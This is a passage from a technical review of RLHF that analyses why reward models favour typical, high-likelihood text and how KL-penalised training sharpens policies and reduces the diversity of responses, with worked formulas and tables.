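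Average ratings rose with likelihood until the total log-probability reached −58.09, then fell. At 30 tokens, that is about −1.9 per token, or a perplexity of 7. The paper's examples show why ratings were low at both ends. A continuation with a log-probability of −229 was a string of names and broken words, while two at −14 and −23 mostly repeated the prompt. Two reasonable continuations were in between, at −74 and −86.

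Much of the rising part of the curve could come from raters preferring sentences to gibberish, which is a real difference in quality, so it doesn't by itself show that they prefer familiar wording. The falling part shows that people don't want the most predictable text a model can produce.

Fewer than 0.5 percent of GPT-2's ordinary samples lay beyond the peak, where human ratings fall as text becomes more likely. If a reward model's training comparisons contain almost no such text, the model has little chance to learn that ratings drop there, even if the labels are perfect. It may keep giving higher rewards as likelihood rises, and a policy that moves toward more likely text would then keep gaining reward after human ratings had started to fall.

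*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) explains the shape by proposing that good text carries about as much information as the model's samples do on average, an amount equal to the model's entropy. Text that is much more likely than this carries too little information, and text that is much less likely carries too much. In the paper's experiments, both human and machine-written text fit this pattern. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) cautions that the relationship between likelihood and quality may change after RLHF, because training has already pushed the model toward text that a reward model scores highly.

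Later ratings also show that searching for the most likely text gives poor results. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) analyzed 300 public ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, got the lowest average, 2.00, compared with 3.26 for human text. But avoiding predictable text is not enough to make it good. Contrastive search, which penalizes repetition and produced some of the text that was hardest to identify as machine-written, averaged only 2.30.

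For fiction, less predictable text may even receive higher reward. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) compared 28 language models' continuations of professionally written short stories with the original text. A reward model trained on experts' preferences between pieces of creative writing scored the quality of the continuations. Scores rose slightly with unpredictability, with an average rank correlation of 0.07 for human continuations and 0.11 for machine ones. In about a third of the combinations of model and dataset, quality peaked and then fell as unpredictability increased. For human text, the peak was almost two standard deviations above the average unpredictability.

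Sui compares this shape to the Wundt curve, which the psychologist Daniel Berlyne used to describe how aesthetic pleasure peaks at a fairly high level of novelty. Allowing for the curve improved the statistical fit very little, and the correlations seem too small to support the paper's conclusion that uncertainty "strongly correlates" with quality. The result is still useful here because the scores came from a reward model. Expert labels seem to have produced a reward model with no general preference for predictable text, as we would expect if the preference comes from human labels. But the genre and the base model also differed from those in ordinary RLHF, so the labels may not be the only cause.

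### What reward models inherit

Some of the best evidence for the pretraining explanation comes from work on values rather than wording. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) revisits ten reward models that some of the same researchers had tested on one-word answers. In the earlier data, the choice of base model accounted for 27 percent of the variance in how differently the reward models ranked tokens. One developer had trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favored variants of "Freedom".

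To measure the difference, the new study used psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "family" and "friendship". The reward models scored these words as answers to 54 prompts, half about good things and half about bad ones. On the positive prompts, agency words ranked higher in Llama-based reward models and communion words ranked higher in Gemma-based ones. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts. The differences were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations, conventionally a small to medium effect.

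Christian, Thompson and colleagues then looked for the same split in the underlying language models. They calculated the log-probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 nouns from the lists. The split appeared in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions, so it existed before either model had any preference training. They also treated the difference between two models' log-probabilities as a reward, much as DPO does, after adjusting it to discount tokens that neither model would produce. In all 21 pairings of an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, Llama favored "Freedom" over "Love" relative to Gemma. The gap generally grew with model size.

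Finally, they trained their own reward models from the two small instruction-tuned models, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four checkpoints, which were 1,000 steps apart, then persisted from about a third of the way through training.

To test whether more data would close the gap, they trained reward models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a different dataset, Unified Feedback. More data narrowed the gap, but closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. The choice of dataset made little difference. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from those based on Llama and Gemma after 100,000 comparisons.

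Another pair of reward models, trained by other researchers on more than 630,000 comparisons, also kept a large gap. This is weaker evidence that data can't remove what reward models inherit from their base models, because the training method was designed to preserve the network's ability to generate text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues point out that it may have preserved the base model's values too.

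These experiments show that reward models inherit values from pretraining, but they don't directly show that reward models inherit a preference for frequent text. They compare two model families on words about values. If both families give common phrases a high probability and both kinds of reward model favor those phrases, that shared preference cancels out in the comparison. The likelihoods and the rewards may also have a common cause. Llama may have learned from its training text that freedom is good, which could raise both the word's probability and its later reward. Still, the result makes it plausible that a reward model could inherit a preference for likely text from its base model in the same way.

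Two results from Fein and colleagues make it less convincing that reward models simply inherit their preference for typical text from pretrained likelihoods. First, their reward models did not most favor the styles of the language models most closely related to them. Second, one of the five reward models was based on DeBERTa, which was pretrained to detect replaced words rather than predict the next one. It had no next-token likelihoods to inherit, yet its rewards correlated with the language models' styles about as strongly as those of the other four. They suggest that reward models may learn familiar styles from the preference data, much of which contains responses by Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

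LLM judges tend to favor text to which they assign high probability, which seems to support the pretraining explanation. Tian and colleagues describe perplexity in their math experiment as a measure of how close a solution is to the judge's own style. But those judges had already been through instruction tuning, and often preference training, so their behavior doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining either.

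### Reward models can exaggerate the labels

Even when a preference comes from human labels, a reward model may learn it at a different strength. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to make responses longer, more structured, more full of jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of responses, and four reward models scored the same pairs. On average, the features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices but +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

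All four reward models were trained on Skywork data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, when only one response was structured as a list, it was preferred 65.5 percent of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4 percent. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that standard training magnifies small imbalances like these. Part of the gap between the models' preferences and the human judgments may instead reflect disagreement between groups of raters, because the people who judged the rewritten pairs had not labeled the training data.

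If likelihood works in the same way, a bias that makes raters choose the more typical response 57 percent of the time could become much stronger in the reward model. However, the five features are poor substitutes for likelihood. The reward models chose both vague and jargon-heavy rewrites more often than people did. Vague statements are usually predictable, but one of the jargon-heavy examples uses "hemodynamic homeostasis", a rare phrase in answers about exercise.

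### How to tell the explanations apart

The two explanations predict different results when researchers change one ingredient of a reward model and keep the others fixed.

| Experiment | If labels are the source | If pretraining is the source |
|---|---|---|
| Same labels, different base model | The preference stays about the same | The preference follows the new base model's likelihoods |
| Same base model, labels that favor likely and unlikely text equally | The preference disappears | The preference remains, at least with little data |
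| Repeated tests during training | The preference starts near zero and grows | The preference is strongest early and fades |

Changing the base model is the easiest of these experiments, but it can miss a preference that all the base models get from pretraining. Llama and Gemma were trained on similar kinds of text and probably assign high probability to mostly the same common phrases. If reward models built on either one inherit a preference for those phrases, swapping the base model will change little, and the result will look like support for the label explanation.

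Changing the labels would be a more informative test. Researchers could choose comparisons in which the more probable response wins exactly half the time, train a reward model on them, and test it on pairs of equally good responses. They would need to choose the comparisons carefully, because more probable responses are sometimes better, and forcing an even split could teach the reward model to undervalue clear or correct answers. None of the studies here included this experiment.

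Christian, Thompson and colleagues found that the gap in values between their reward models was largest early in training and then shrank, as in the last column of the table. They have released their checkpoints, so it would be easy to score ordinary responses with them and see whether a preference for likely text follows the same pattern.

In DPO, the policy and πref are identical before training, so the implicit reward of every response is zero. Any preference for likely text in that reward must develop during training, either from the comparisons or from how the network generalizes from them. A separate reward model trained on the same comparisons could also start with a preference from its base model. If both favored likely text equally after training, the base model would be a less plausible source of the reward model's preference.

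The two sources can also reinforce each other. More data reduced the gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models because training on the same labels moved both toward the same values. A preference for typical text may not fade with more data. If raters also favor likely responses, as the HelpSteer results suggest, more of their labels would maintain the preference even after the base model's influence had faded.

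## Does the KL penalty reduce diversity when the reward is unbiased?

Even if a reward model scored only true quality, with a typicality weight α of zero, training could still make responses less varied. Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty prevents that loss or contributes to it. Korbak and colleagues think the penalty helps preserve variety, because it makes the optimal policy a Bayesian update of the reference policy, which keeps some of that policy's variety, instead of one that always gives the highest-scoring response.

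Korbak and colleagues support this view with earlier experiments in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation, where maximizing reward alone made text less fluent and less varied. They also note that methods that train a model to match a target distribution, without maximizing any reward, work well too. From this they conclude that RLHF succeeds because of the KL penalty and not because of reward maximization.

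Whether a KL penalty preserves useful variety depends on how probable it keeps different responses. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that the optimal policy under the penalty gives a nonzero probability to every response that has one under the reference policy, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. But that probability could be 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small for any user to ever see the response.

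### From reward gaps to probability gaps

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, worked out those sizes from the log-ratio of two responses under the optimal policy π⋆:

log[π⋆(a)/π⋆(b)] = log[πref(a)/πref(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β

If πref makes both responses equally likely, the first term on the right is zero and the ratio is exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β). At a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better response about 2.7 × 10⁴³ (e¹⁰⁰) times as likely. At a β of 0.1, the same gap makes it only 2.7 times as likely. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus doesn't help, because the ratio still depends exponentially on the reward gap.

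These factors overstate how easily one exact response can receive most of the probability. A 200-token response with an average log-probability of −1 per token has a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰ under πref. If every other response scored 0.1 lower, a β of 0.001 would raise its probability only to about e⁻¹⁰⁰. It would need a lead of more than 0.2 to receive most of the probability. A *kind* of answer can do so with a much smaller lead, because the probabilities of its many possible wordings add up. If the reference policy recommends coffee half the time and tea half the time, and every coffee response scores 0.1 higher, tea almost disappears at the same β.

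When two responses have equal rewards, the last term in the formula is zero, and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under πref, whatever the value of β. Two correct answers that start at 0.8 and 0.2 keep their four-to-one ratio even if β is lowered. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity because they want every high-reward response to have a high probability. But the imbalance was already in the reference policy, so training has not reduced the variety among correct answers.

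Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, reads the same case more favorably. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and no penalty, a policy that always repeats one correct answer scores as well as a policy that uses all of them. Any positive β breaks this tie. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy with its wrong answers filtered out, which is the closest policy to πref that never makes a mistake. A β well above zero can still filter out most wrong answers. If the reference policy is right 10 percent of the time, a β of about 0.23 gives an optimal policy that is right 90 percent of the time.

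The remaining case is a better response that is also rarer. In one of their simulations, GX-Chen and colleagues gave a familiar response a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under πref, and a rarer response a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of about −5.95. The two are equally likely under π⋆ when

β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132

As predicted, the more likely response changed when β was lowered from 0.15 to 0.10. In this example, strengthening the penalty by raising β above 0.132 reduces variety, because it moves the better response's share of the pair from 50 percent back toward 13 percent, its share under πref. Lowering β below 0.132 also reduces variety, but in favor of the better response, whose share reaches 96 percent at β = 0.05. Each response gets at least a fifth of the pair's probability only when β is between about 0.08 and 0.49. With three or more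 good responses, there is usually no single β that makes them all equally likely.

The title of the paper claims more than these results support. In the preprint's introduction, GX-Chen and colleagues limit the equal-reward case to correct answers with vastly different reference probabilities. The preprint's abstract and the rewritten abstract of the ICLR 2026 version both omit this condition. One proceedings site lists the ICLR version as *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026). Its abstract also gives more weight to the type of penalty, including it among the factors that define the optimal distribution. According to the preprint, variety depends primarily on other factors, such as the strength of the penalty. Both versions mainly claim that the objective itself often has a concentrated optimum, whatever algorithm a developer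 uses to reach it.

### Does the direction of the divergence matter?

The usual penalty, KL(π‖πref), is called the reverse KL divergence, and KL(πref‖π) is the forward one. Textbooks explain the difference by fitting a single bell curve to a target distribution with two peaks. Minimizing the reverse divergence puts the curve on one peak, because this divergence becomes very large when the curve puts probability where the target has almost none. Minimizing the forward divergence stretches the curve across both peaks, because missing either one makes that divergence large. Researchers therefore call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering".

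Many papers blame reverse KL for the loss of diversity during reinforcement learning. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) criticizes several methods designed to preserve diversity for still minimizing reverse KL. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) argues that a different divergence can keep a model from getting worse at solving problems when it has several attempts.

GX-Chen and colleagues object that the bell curve fits only one peak because it has only one itself, while a language model can represent many. If the model can match the target exactly, both divergences are zero when it does, and the policy has as many peaks as the target. The target is π⋆, not πref, so the shape of π⋆ determines how varied the best policy is.

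Switching to a forward penalty changes the target as well. The best policy then has the form

πfwd(y) = β · πref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Responses with equal rewards have equal denominators, so they keep their reference ratio here too. A forward penalty therefore does nothing to balance equally good answers.

However, the emphasis on the two penalties' shared failure understates how much they differ when rewards are unequal. The table shows the probability of the worse response under each formula, for two responses that are equally likely under πref and whose rewards differ by 0.1.

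| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.005 |

As β falls, the worse response's probability shrinks exponentially in 1/β under the reverse penalty but only in proportion to β under the forward penalty. At a β of 0.001, the worse response still appears once in 200 samples under the forward penalty. This adds slightly more variety, but it does so by keeping a response that scored lower. The difference matters in practice because GRPO's usual estimate of the penalty gives, token by token, the gradient of the forward divergence.

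GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training with a forward KL penalty isn't equivalent to minimizing a forward KL divergence to any fixed target, so it isn't necessarily mass-covering in the textbook sense.

### When training misses the optimum

In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues found more collapse than their formula predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce 1 or 2 with equal probability. A correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Since the two answers earn equal rewards, the optimal policy should keep the reference policy's ratio of 1s to 2s. But across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favored. Unless the reference policy almost never produced a 2, something in training must have made the imbalance worse.

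Dymetman suggests two reasons why this could happen. First, the model may be unable to represent the optimal policy. An autoregressive model, which writes one token at a time, can easily repeat one correct answer, but spreading probability over all correct answers in the right proportions is much harder. Dymetman cites work showing that some autoregressive models cannot do it. If the model cannot represent the optimal policy exactly, a policy that concentrates on a few correct answers may be the best one it can represent.

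Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens drawn from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which makes 9 of the 27 possible sequences correct. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot compare the last token with the first. It can guarantee a match only by producing less varied sequences. At a β of 0.2, the trained policy put 97 percent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token. At 0.1, it put 97 percent on one of them. The filtered reference policy would have given about half its probability to the six correct sequences that the trained policy dropped.

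The textbook intuition about forward and reverse KL holds again in this setting. The policy that minimized the forward divergence from the filtered reference stayed much closer to it, but only about 39 percent of its sequences were correct, barely more than the base model's 35 percent. The reverse-KL policy was almost always correct. A language model can use its whole context, so it is far less restricted than this toy policy, and Dymetman presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. The toy result still shows why a different divergence can help in practice, even if it wouldn't help a model that reached the exact optimum.

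The second reason is the path that training takes. When Dymetman let the toy policy see both earlier tokens, it could represent the filtered reference exactly, but it still collapsed when trained with a small β. Early steps pushed so hard toward correct answers that the policy concentrated on a few of them before it could approach the filtered reference. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximizing average reward. On this account, the KL penalty counteracts that pressure without removing it, and developers must tune it carefully.

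Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, trained Qwen and Phi models on verifiable rewards with five recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty and GRPO with a Jensen–Shannon penalty, which treats the two distributions symmetrically. With every recipe, accuracy on a 2026 mathematics test eventually fell sharply, which they attribute to the loss of distinct solution strategies. They prove that neither penalty, at a fixed strength β, can prevent the model from concentrating on the best strategy once that strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to β.

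The theorem gives each strategy a single reward. Suppose that reward is the strategy's success rate, and two equally common strategies succeed 90 and 80 percent of the time. With a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, the theorem implies that the weaker strategy disappears. But a policy that could drop the failed attempts and keep the successful ones would use the two strategies in a ratio of nine to eight. How much variety survives therefore depends on whether training can separate good responses from bad ones *within* a strategy, which the theorem doesn't address.

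### Preference collapse with a perfect reward

Verifiable rewards concern correctness, but many prompts ask for an opinion or a recommendation. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) want a model's answers to such prompts to match people's preferences. If 60 percent of people prefer coffee to tea, the model should recommend coffee 60 percent of the time. They find that standard RLHF misses this target in general, even with a perfect reward model and perfect training.

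Replacing the reward gap with the Bradley–Terry log-odds of preference in the ratio for the optimal policy shows why:

π⋆(a)/π⋆(b) = [πref(a)/πref(b)] · [P(a preferred)/P(b preferred)]^(1/β)

The policy matches people's preferences for every pair of responses only if β is 1 and πref makes all responses equally likely. A smaller β exaggerates the majority preference, and a non-uniform πref shifts the policy toward the responses that πref already makes more likely.

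If 60 percent of people prefer coffee, the preference odds are 1.5. If the reference policy is evenly split and β is 0.1, the optimal odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model recommends coffee about 98 percent of the time. The table shows how often it recommends coffee for other values.

| Coffee under πref | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 94% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
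| 80% | 86% | 90% | 99.6% |

If the reference policy recommends coffee only 20 percent of the time, the model trained at a β of 1 still favors tea, even though most people prefer coffee. At a β of 0.1, the majority's choice dominates in every row. A stronger penalty therefore protects the minority's choice when the reference policy is balanced, but it can override the majority's preference when the reference policy leans toward the minority.

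Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case of an uneven reference policy "preference collapse." If πref recommends coffee 1 percent of the time and β is 1, the trained model recommends it only 1.5 percent of the time, although 60 percent of people prefer it. Replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence, a family that includes both directions of KL, doesn't remove this dependence on the reference policy. Xiao and colleagues therefore propose a preference-matching regularizer.

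Xiao and colleagues measured how uneven real reference policies are by generating two responses to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and comparing the responses' probabilities. One response was often far more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more moderate. They suspect that differences in length are responsible.

This evidence for preference collapse is weaker than it looks. A one-line recommendation of coffee can be e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as a full paragraph recommending tea, even if the model recommends both drinks equally often. The tea paragraph is only one of a huge number of possible tea responses. To find out whether the reference policy gives an opinion low probability, researchers would need to add up the probabilities of all responses that express it, or sample many responses and count how many do.

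### When is the majority answer enough?

When a task has a single correct answer, as in arithmetic or factual questions, users want the majority's answer every time. If 60 percent of raters pick the right answer to an arithmetic problem and 40 percent pick a wrong one, the disagreement comes from mistakes, and a model that matched the raters' split would be wrong 40 percent of the time. The policy with a β of 0.1 would be wrong only about 2 percent of the time. Xiao and colleagues accept this and ask for preference matching only where the answer depends on opinion or taste.

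Even in matters of taste, the majority answer is often the best single guess. Suppose 60 percent of users prefer coffee and 40 percent prefer tea, and a model that knows nothing about the user can make one recommendation. Always recommending coffee suits 60 percent of users. Recommending coffee 60 percent of the time and tea 40 percent of the time suits only 52 percent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), because the model often offers tea to people who prefer coffee.

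The advantage reverses when users see more than one suggestion. With two independent samples, the preference-matching policy offers 76 percent of users their preferred drink at least once, while the 98/2 policy does so for only 61 percent. Variety is therefore valuable for brainstorming, for lists of gift ideas or story openings, and for any request that a person repeats hoping for something new. It also matters when people use a model's answers to estimate what a population thinks. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether its customers are split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, and it can't learn that from a model that always names the majority's favorite.

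Variety can also help with tasks that need only one final output. Korbak and colleagues note that in translation the single most likely output is often poor, and that methods that compare many samples choose better ones. A common technique for reasoning problems is to sample several solutions and take the most frequent final answer, which works only if the samples don't all repeat the same mistake. Dymetman cites findings that training on verifiable rewards raises accuracy on the first attempt but lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, sometimes below the base model's. A programmer who can run a test suite on 50 candidate programs needs only one that passes, and may do better with a model that tries several approaches than with one that is right slightly more often on its first try.

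## Do the two preferences add up?

With an unbiased reward, equally good responses keep the proportions they had under the reference policy. A reward that also favors typical text changes those proportions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues write such a reward as

r(x,y) = rtrue(x,y) + α log πref(y|x) + ε(x)

where rtrue is the true reward, α is the typicality weight and ε(x) is an error that depends only on the prompt. The formula assumes that the reward model and the KL penalty measure typicality with the same πref. On that assumption, the two preferences add up when an unusual response is better than a typical one. When the responses are equally good, the penalty works against the bias.

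### One exponent for both preferences

The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β). Inserting the biased reward gives

π⋆(y|x) ∝ πref(y|x) · exp([rtrue(x,y) + α log πref(y|x)]/β) = πref(y|x)^γ · exp(rtrue(x,y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The second step works because exp((α/β) log πref) equals πref^(α/β). The error ε(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it is absorbed into the normalizing constant. In the sharpening exponent γ = 1 + α/β, the 1 comes from the KL penalty and α/β comes from the reward. If πref is a Bayesian prior, as Korbak and colleagues propose, the posterior counts that prior γ times, which is twice when α equals β.

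The same formula holds for DPO. If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with this biased reward, the policy that best fits those choices is again πref^γ · exp(rtrue/β), even though DPO doesn't use a separate reward model.

A real reward model also makes errors that differ between responses to the same prompt, and those don't cancel. Each error multiplies its response's probability by exp(error/β), so when β is small, random errors can also concentrate the policy on a few responses, though not necessarily typical ones.

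Writing out the training objective shows which half of the KL penalty the bias strengthens:

E[rtrue] + α E[log πref] − β KL(π‖πref) = E[rtrue] + (α + β) E[log πref] + β H(π)

The weight on the cross-entropy term rises from β to α + β, while the weight on the entropy term stays at β, so πref no longer optimizes the two terms combined.

Korbak and colleagues point out that the penalty can also be treated as part of the reward. Each response then earns rtrue + (α + β) log πref − β log π, where the last term is a bonus for responses that the policy rarely produces. At the optimum, every response earns the same total, because otherwise the policy could gain by moving probability to the responses that earn more. Setting the totals for two responses a and b equal gives

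β log[π⋆(a)/π⋆(b)] = rtrue(a) − rtrue(b) + (α + β) log[πref(a)/πref(b)]

### A higher bar for unusual responses

Suppose response b is D nats less likely than response a under πref, or e^D times less likely. By the formula above, the two are equally likely after training if b's true reward is higher by (α + β)D. Without the bias, it would only need to be higher by βD.

With D = 5, response b starts out about 148 times less likely than the other response. At a β of 0.1, it needs a lead of 0.5 in true quality to become equally likely. An α of 0.05 increases the required lead by 0.25, to 0.75, so in this sense the two preferences add. On the Bradley–Terry scale, raters judging only true quality would have to prefer b 68 percent of the time instead of 62 percent.

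Lowering β lowers the bar, but never below αD, which is 0.25 here. With a very small β, the policy gives nearly all its probability to the response with the highest rtrue + α log πref. It can then favor a typical response over a better one if the quality difference is smaller than αD.

### Equally good responses

When two responses have the same true reward, only πref^γ affects their relative probabilities. Suppose a reference policy produces four equally funny jokes about coffee 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the time. The table shows how often the optimal policy produces each joke when α is 0.1. The last column shows how much more true reward a response would need to become as likely as one that is 5 nats more likely under the reference policy.

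| β | γ | Share of each joke (%) | Chance that two requests get the same joke | Lead needed at 5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, if α = 0 | 1 | 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 | 30% | 5β |
| 1 | 1.1 | 41 / 30 / 19 / 9 | 31% | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 53 / 30 / 13 / 3 | 39% | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 64 / 27 / 8 / 1 | 49% | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 96 / 4 / 0 / 0 | 92% | 0.55 |

Here the penalty opposes the bias, which alone would make the policy tell the most typical joke every time. The penalty discourages any move away from πref, including a shift toward πref's most likely response. Weakening the penalty therefore reduces how much better an unusual response must be for the policy to favor it, but also makes the policy more repetitive when the choices are equally good.

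Both effects appear when the optimal policy is rewritten as

π⋆ ∝ [πref · exp(rtrue/(α + β))]^γ

The expression in brackets is the policy that an unbiased reward would produce under a stronger penalty, α + β. The exponent sharpens that policy. For example, if α is 0.05 and β is 0.1, the final policy is the same as one trained on an unbiased reward with a β of 0.15, with every response's probability then raised to the power 1.5.

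Even a tiny bias matters if β is small enough. Without bias, responses tied for the highest reward keep their relative weights even as β approaches zero, as *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes. Any positive α breaks the tie, because the most typical of the tied responses has the highest reward.

Exact ties are rare, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues say roughly equal true rewards are enough for their argument. The formula shows how close they must be. The first joke is four times as likely as the last, a difference of 1.39 nats, so an α of 0.1 gives it a reward advantage of 0.14. If the last joke were better by 0.14, the bias and the difference in quality would cancel, and the ratio would stay at four to one for any β. If it were better by more, a small enough β would make it the most common joke.

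Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, with no KL penalty to limit the typicality bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that the method's effect depends only on how the responses rank by reward. With four samples and equally funny jokes, any typicality bias, however small, would raise the share of the most typical joke from 40 to 87 percent. A larger α would have no further effect because the ranking would be the same.

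### Sharpening whole responses

Zhang, Yu and colleagues compare the exponent γ to temperature scaling, the usual way to make a model's output more or less varied. But standard temperature scaling changes the probabilities of one token at a time, while γ applies to the probability of the whole response. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) shows that the results differ whenever some openings of a response allow more possible continuations than others.

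Suppose a story has two equally likely openings. One leads to 10 equally likely endings and the other to 1,000. A γ of 2 squares each complete story's probability. The 10 endings of the first opening then have a combined weight of 10 × (1/10)², or 1/10, and the 1,000 endings of the second have a combined weight of 1/1,000, so the first opening becomes 100 times as likely as the second. Token-level scaling at the corresponding temperature of 0.5 would leave the two openings equally likely, because it doesn't depend on what comes after them.

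Tomihari and Sato express this with Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If two next tokens are equally likely, sharpening the whole response favors the one whose continuations are less spread out. A typicality bias should therefore favor formulaic kinds of answer over open-ended ones, even when the reference policy begins both equally often. The joke example leaves out this effect because each joke in it has only one wording. A joke that everyone tells word for word would gain more than the table suggests, and one that people tell in many ways would end up with less.

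### Other routes to the formula

*Verbalized Sampling* appears to be the only paper that derives the double counting directly, but several others arrive at a similar formula. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, split the KL penalty into its cross-entropy and entropy terms and give each its own weight. If those weights are b and h, the optimal policy is proportional to

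πref^(b/h) · exp(r/h)

Setting b to α + β and h to β gives the γ formula. Slocum and colleagues make h larger than b to increase variety, whereas a typicality bias makes b larger than h.

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) starts from a different idea of what raters' choices mean. It assumes that there is an ideal language model, πideal, and that raters tend to prefer whichever response πideal makes more likely. The reward is then c · log πideal, where c sets how consistently raters choose the likelier response. Standard RLHF turns this reward into a policy proportional to

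πref · πideal^(c/β)

If the reference policy is already ideal, the result is πideal^(1 + c/β), which is sharper than the ideal. This is the γ formula again, with c in place of α. RLHF would make a perfect model worse even though the raters were unbiased, because their ratings reflect which text is likely under the ideal model, and the KL penalty includes that information a second time.

The paper's remedy is an extra entropy term. With weight c, it changes the optimum to

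πref^(β/(β+c)) · πideal^(c/(β+c))

The two exponents now sum to one, so an ideal reference policy stays unchanged. "Counting twice" can then mean that the objective adds the reward's log-likelihood to the one in the penalty without adding matching entropy. A positive α is a less clear definition, because a log-likelihood in the reward is not a problem by itself.

Log-likelihood can also be the entire reward. Tomihari and Sato obtain an exponent of 1 + 1/β in this case, the same as when α is 1 and all true rewards are equal. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) analyzed this case earlier. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) combines a reward for solving the task with a reference model that has already been sharpened, which also leads to a policy of the form πref^γ · exp(r/β).

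### The published α is per token

A mismatch of units makes the effect look far larger than the data imply. Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α from average log-likelihood per token, but in their derivation α multiplies the log-likelihood of the whole response. Putting their estimate of 0.57 straight into the formula gives a γ of 6.7 at a β of 0.1 and 571 at a β of 0.001. If every response has T tokens, the average is the total divided by T, and the correct exponent is

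γ = 1 + α/(βT)

| Response length | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 1.29 | 3.9 | 29.5 |
| 200 tokens | 1.03 | 1.29 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 tokens | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.6 |

These figures are calculated from one published estimate, not measured on trained policies. The estimate is probably too high, and it may not hold for one-line jokes because it comes from HelpSteer's answers.

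Slocum and colleagues put the usual β for RLHF and DPO between 0.01 and 0.1. For 200-token responses, γ would be between 1.03 and 1.29. Even at 1.29, the four jokes would shift only to about 44, 30, 18 and 7 percent. A β of 0.001 would have a much stronger effect, but many recipes with a penalty this weak use verifiable rewards, so the double counting doesn't arise in them.

An exponent near 1 can still matter because it applies to whole responses, whose probabilities differ enormously. In the story example, where one opening has 10 possible endings and the other has 100 times as many, the first would become 1.14 times as likely as the second at a γ of 1.03, and 3.7 times as likely at 1.29. If the second had a million times as many endings, these ratios would be about 1.5 and 51. Probabilities of 200-token responses can differ by that much, so even the weaker exponent could noticeably favor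 formulaic answers.

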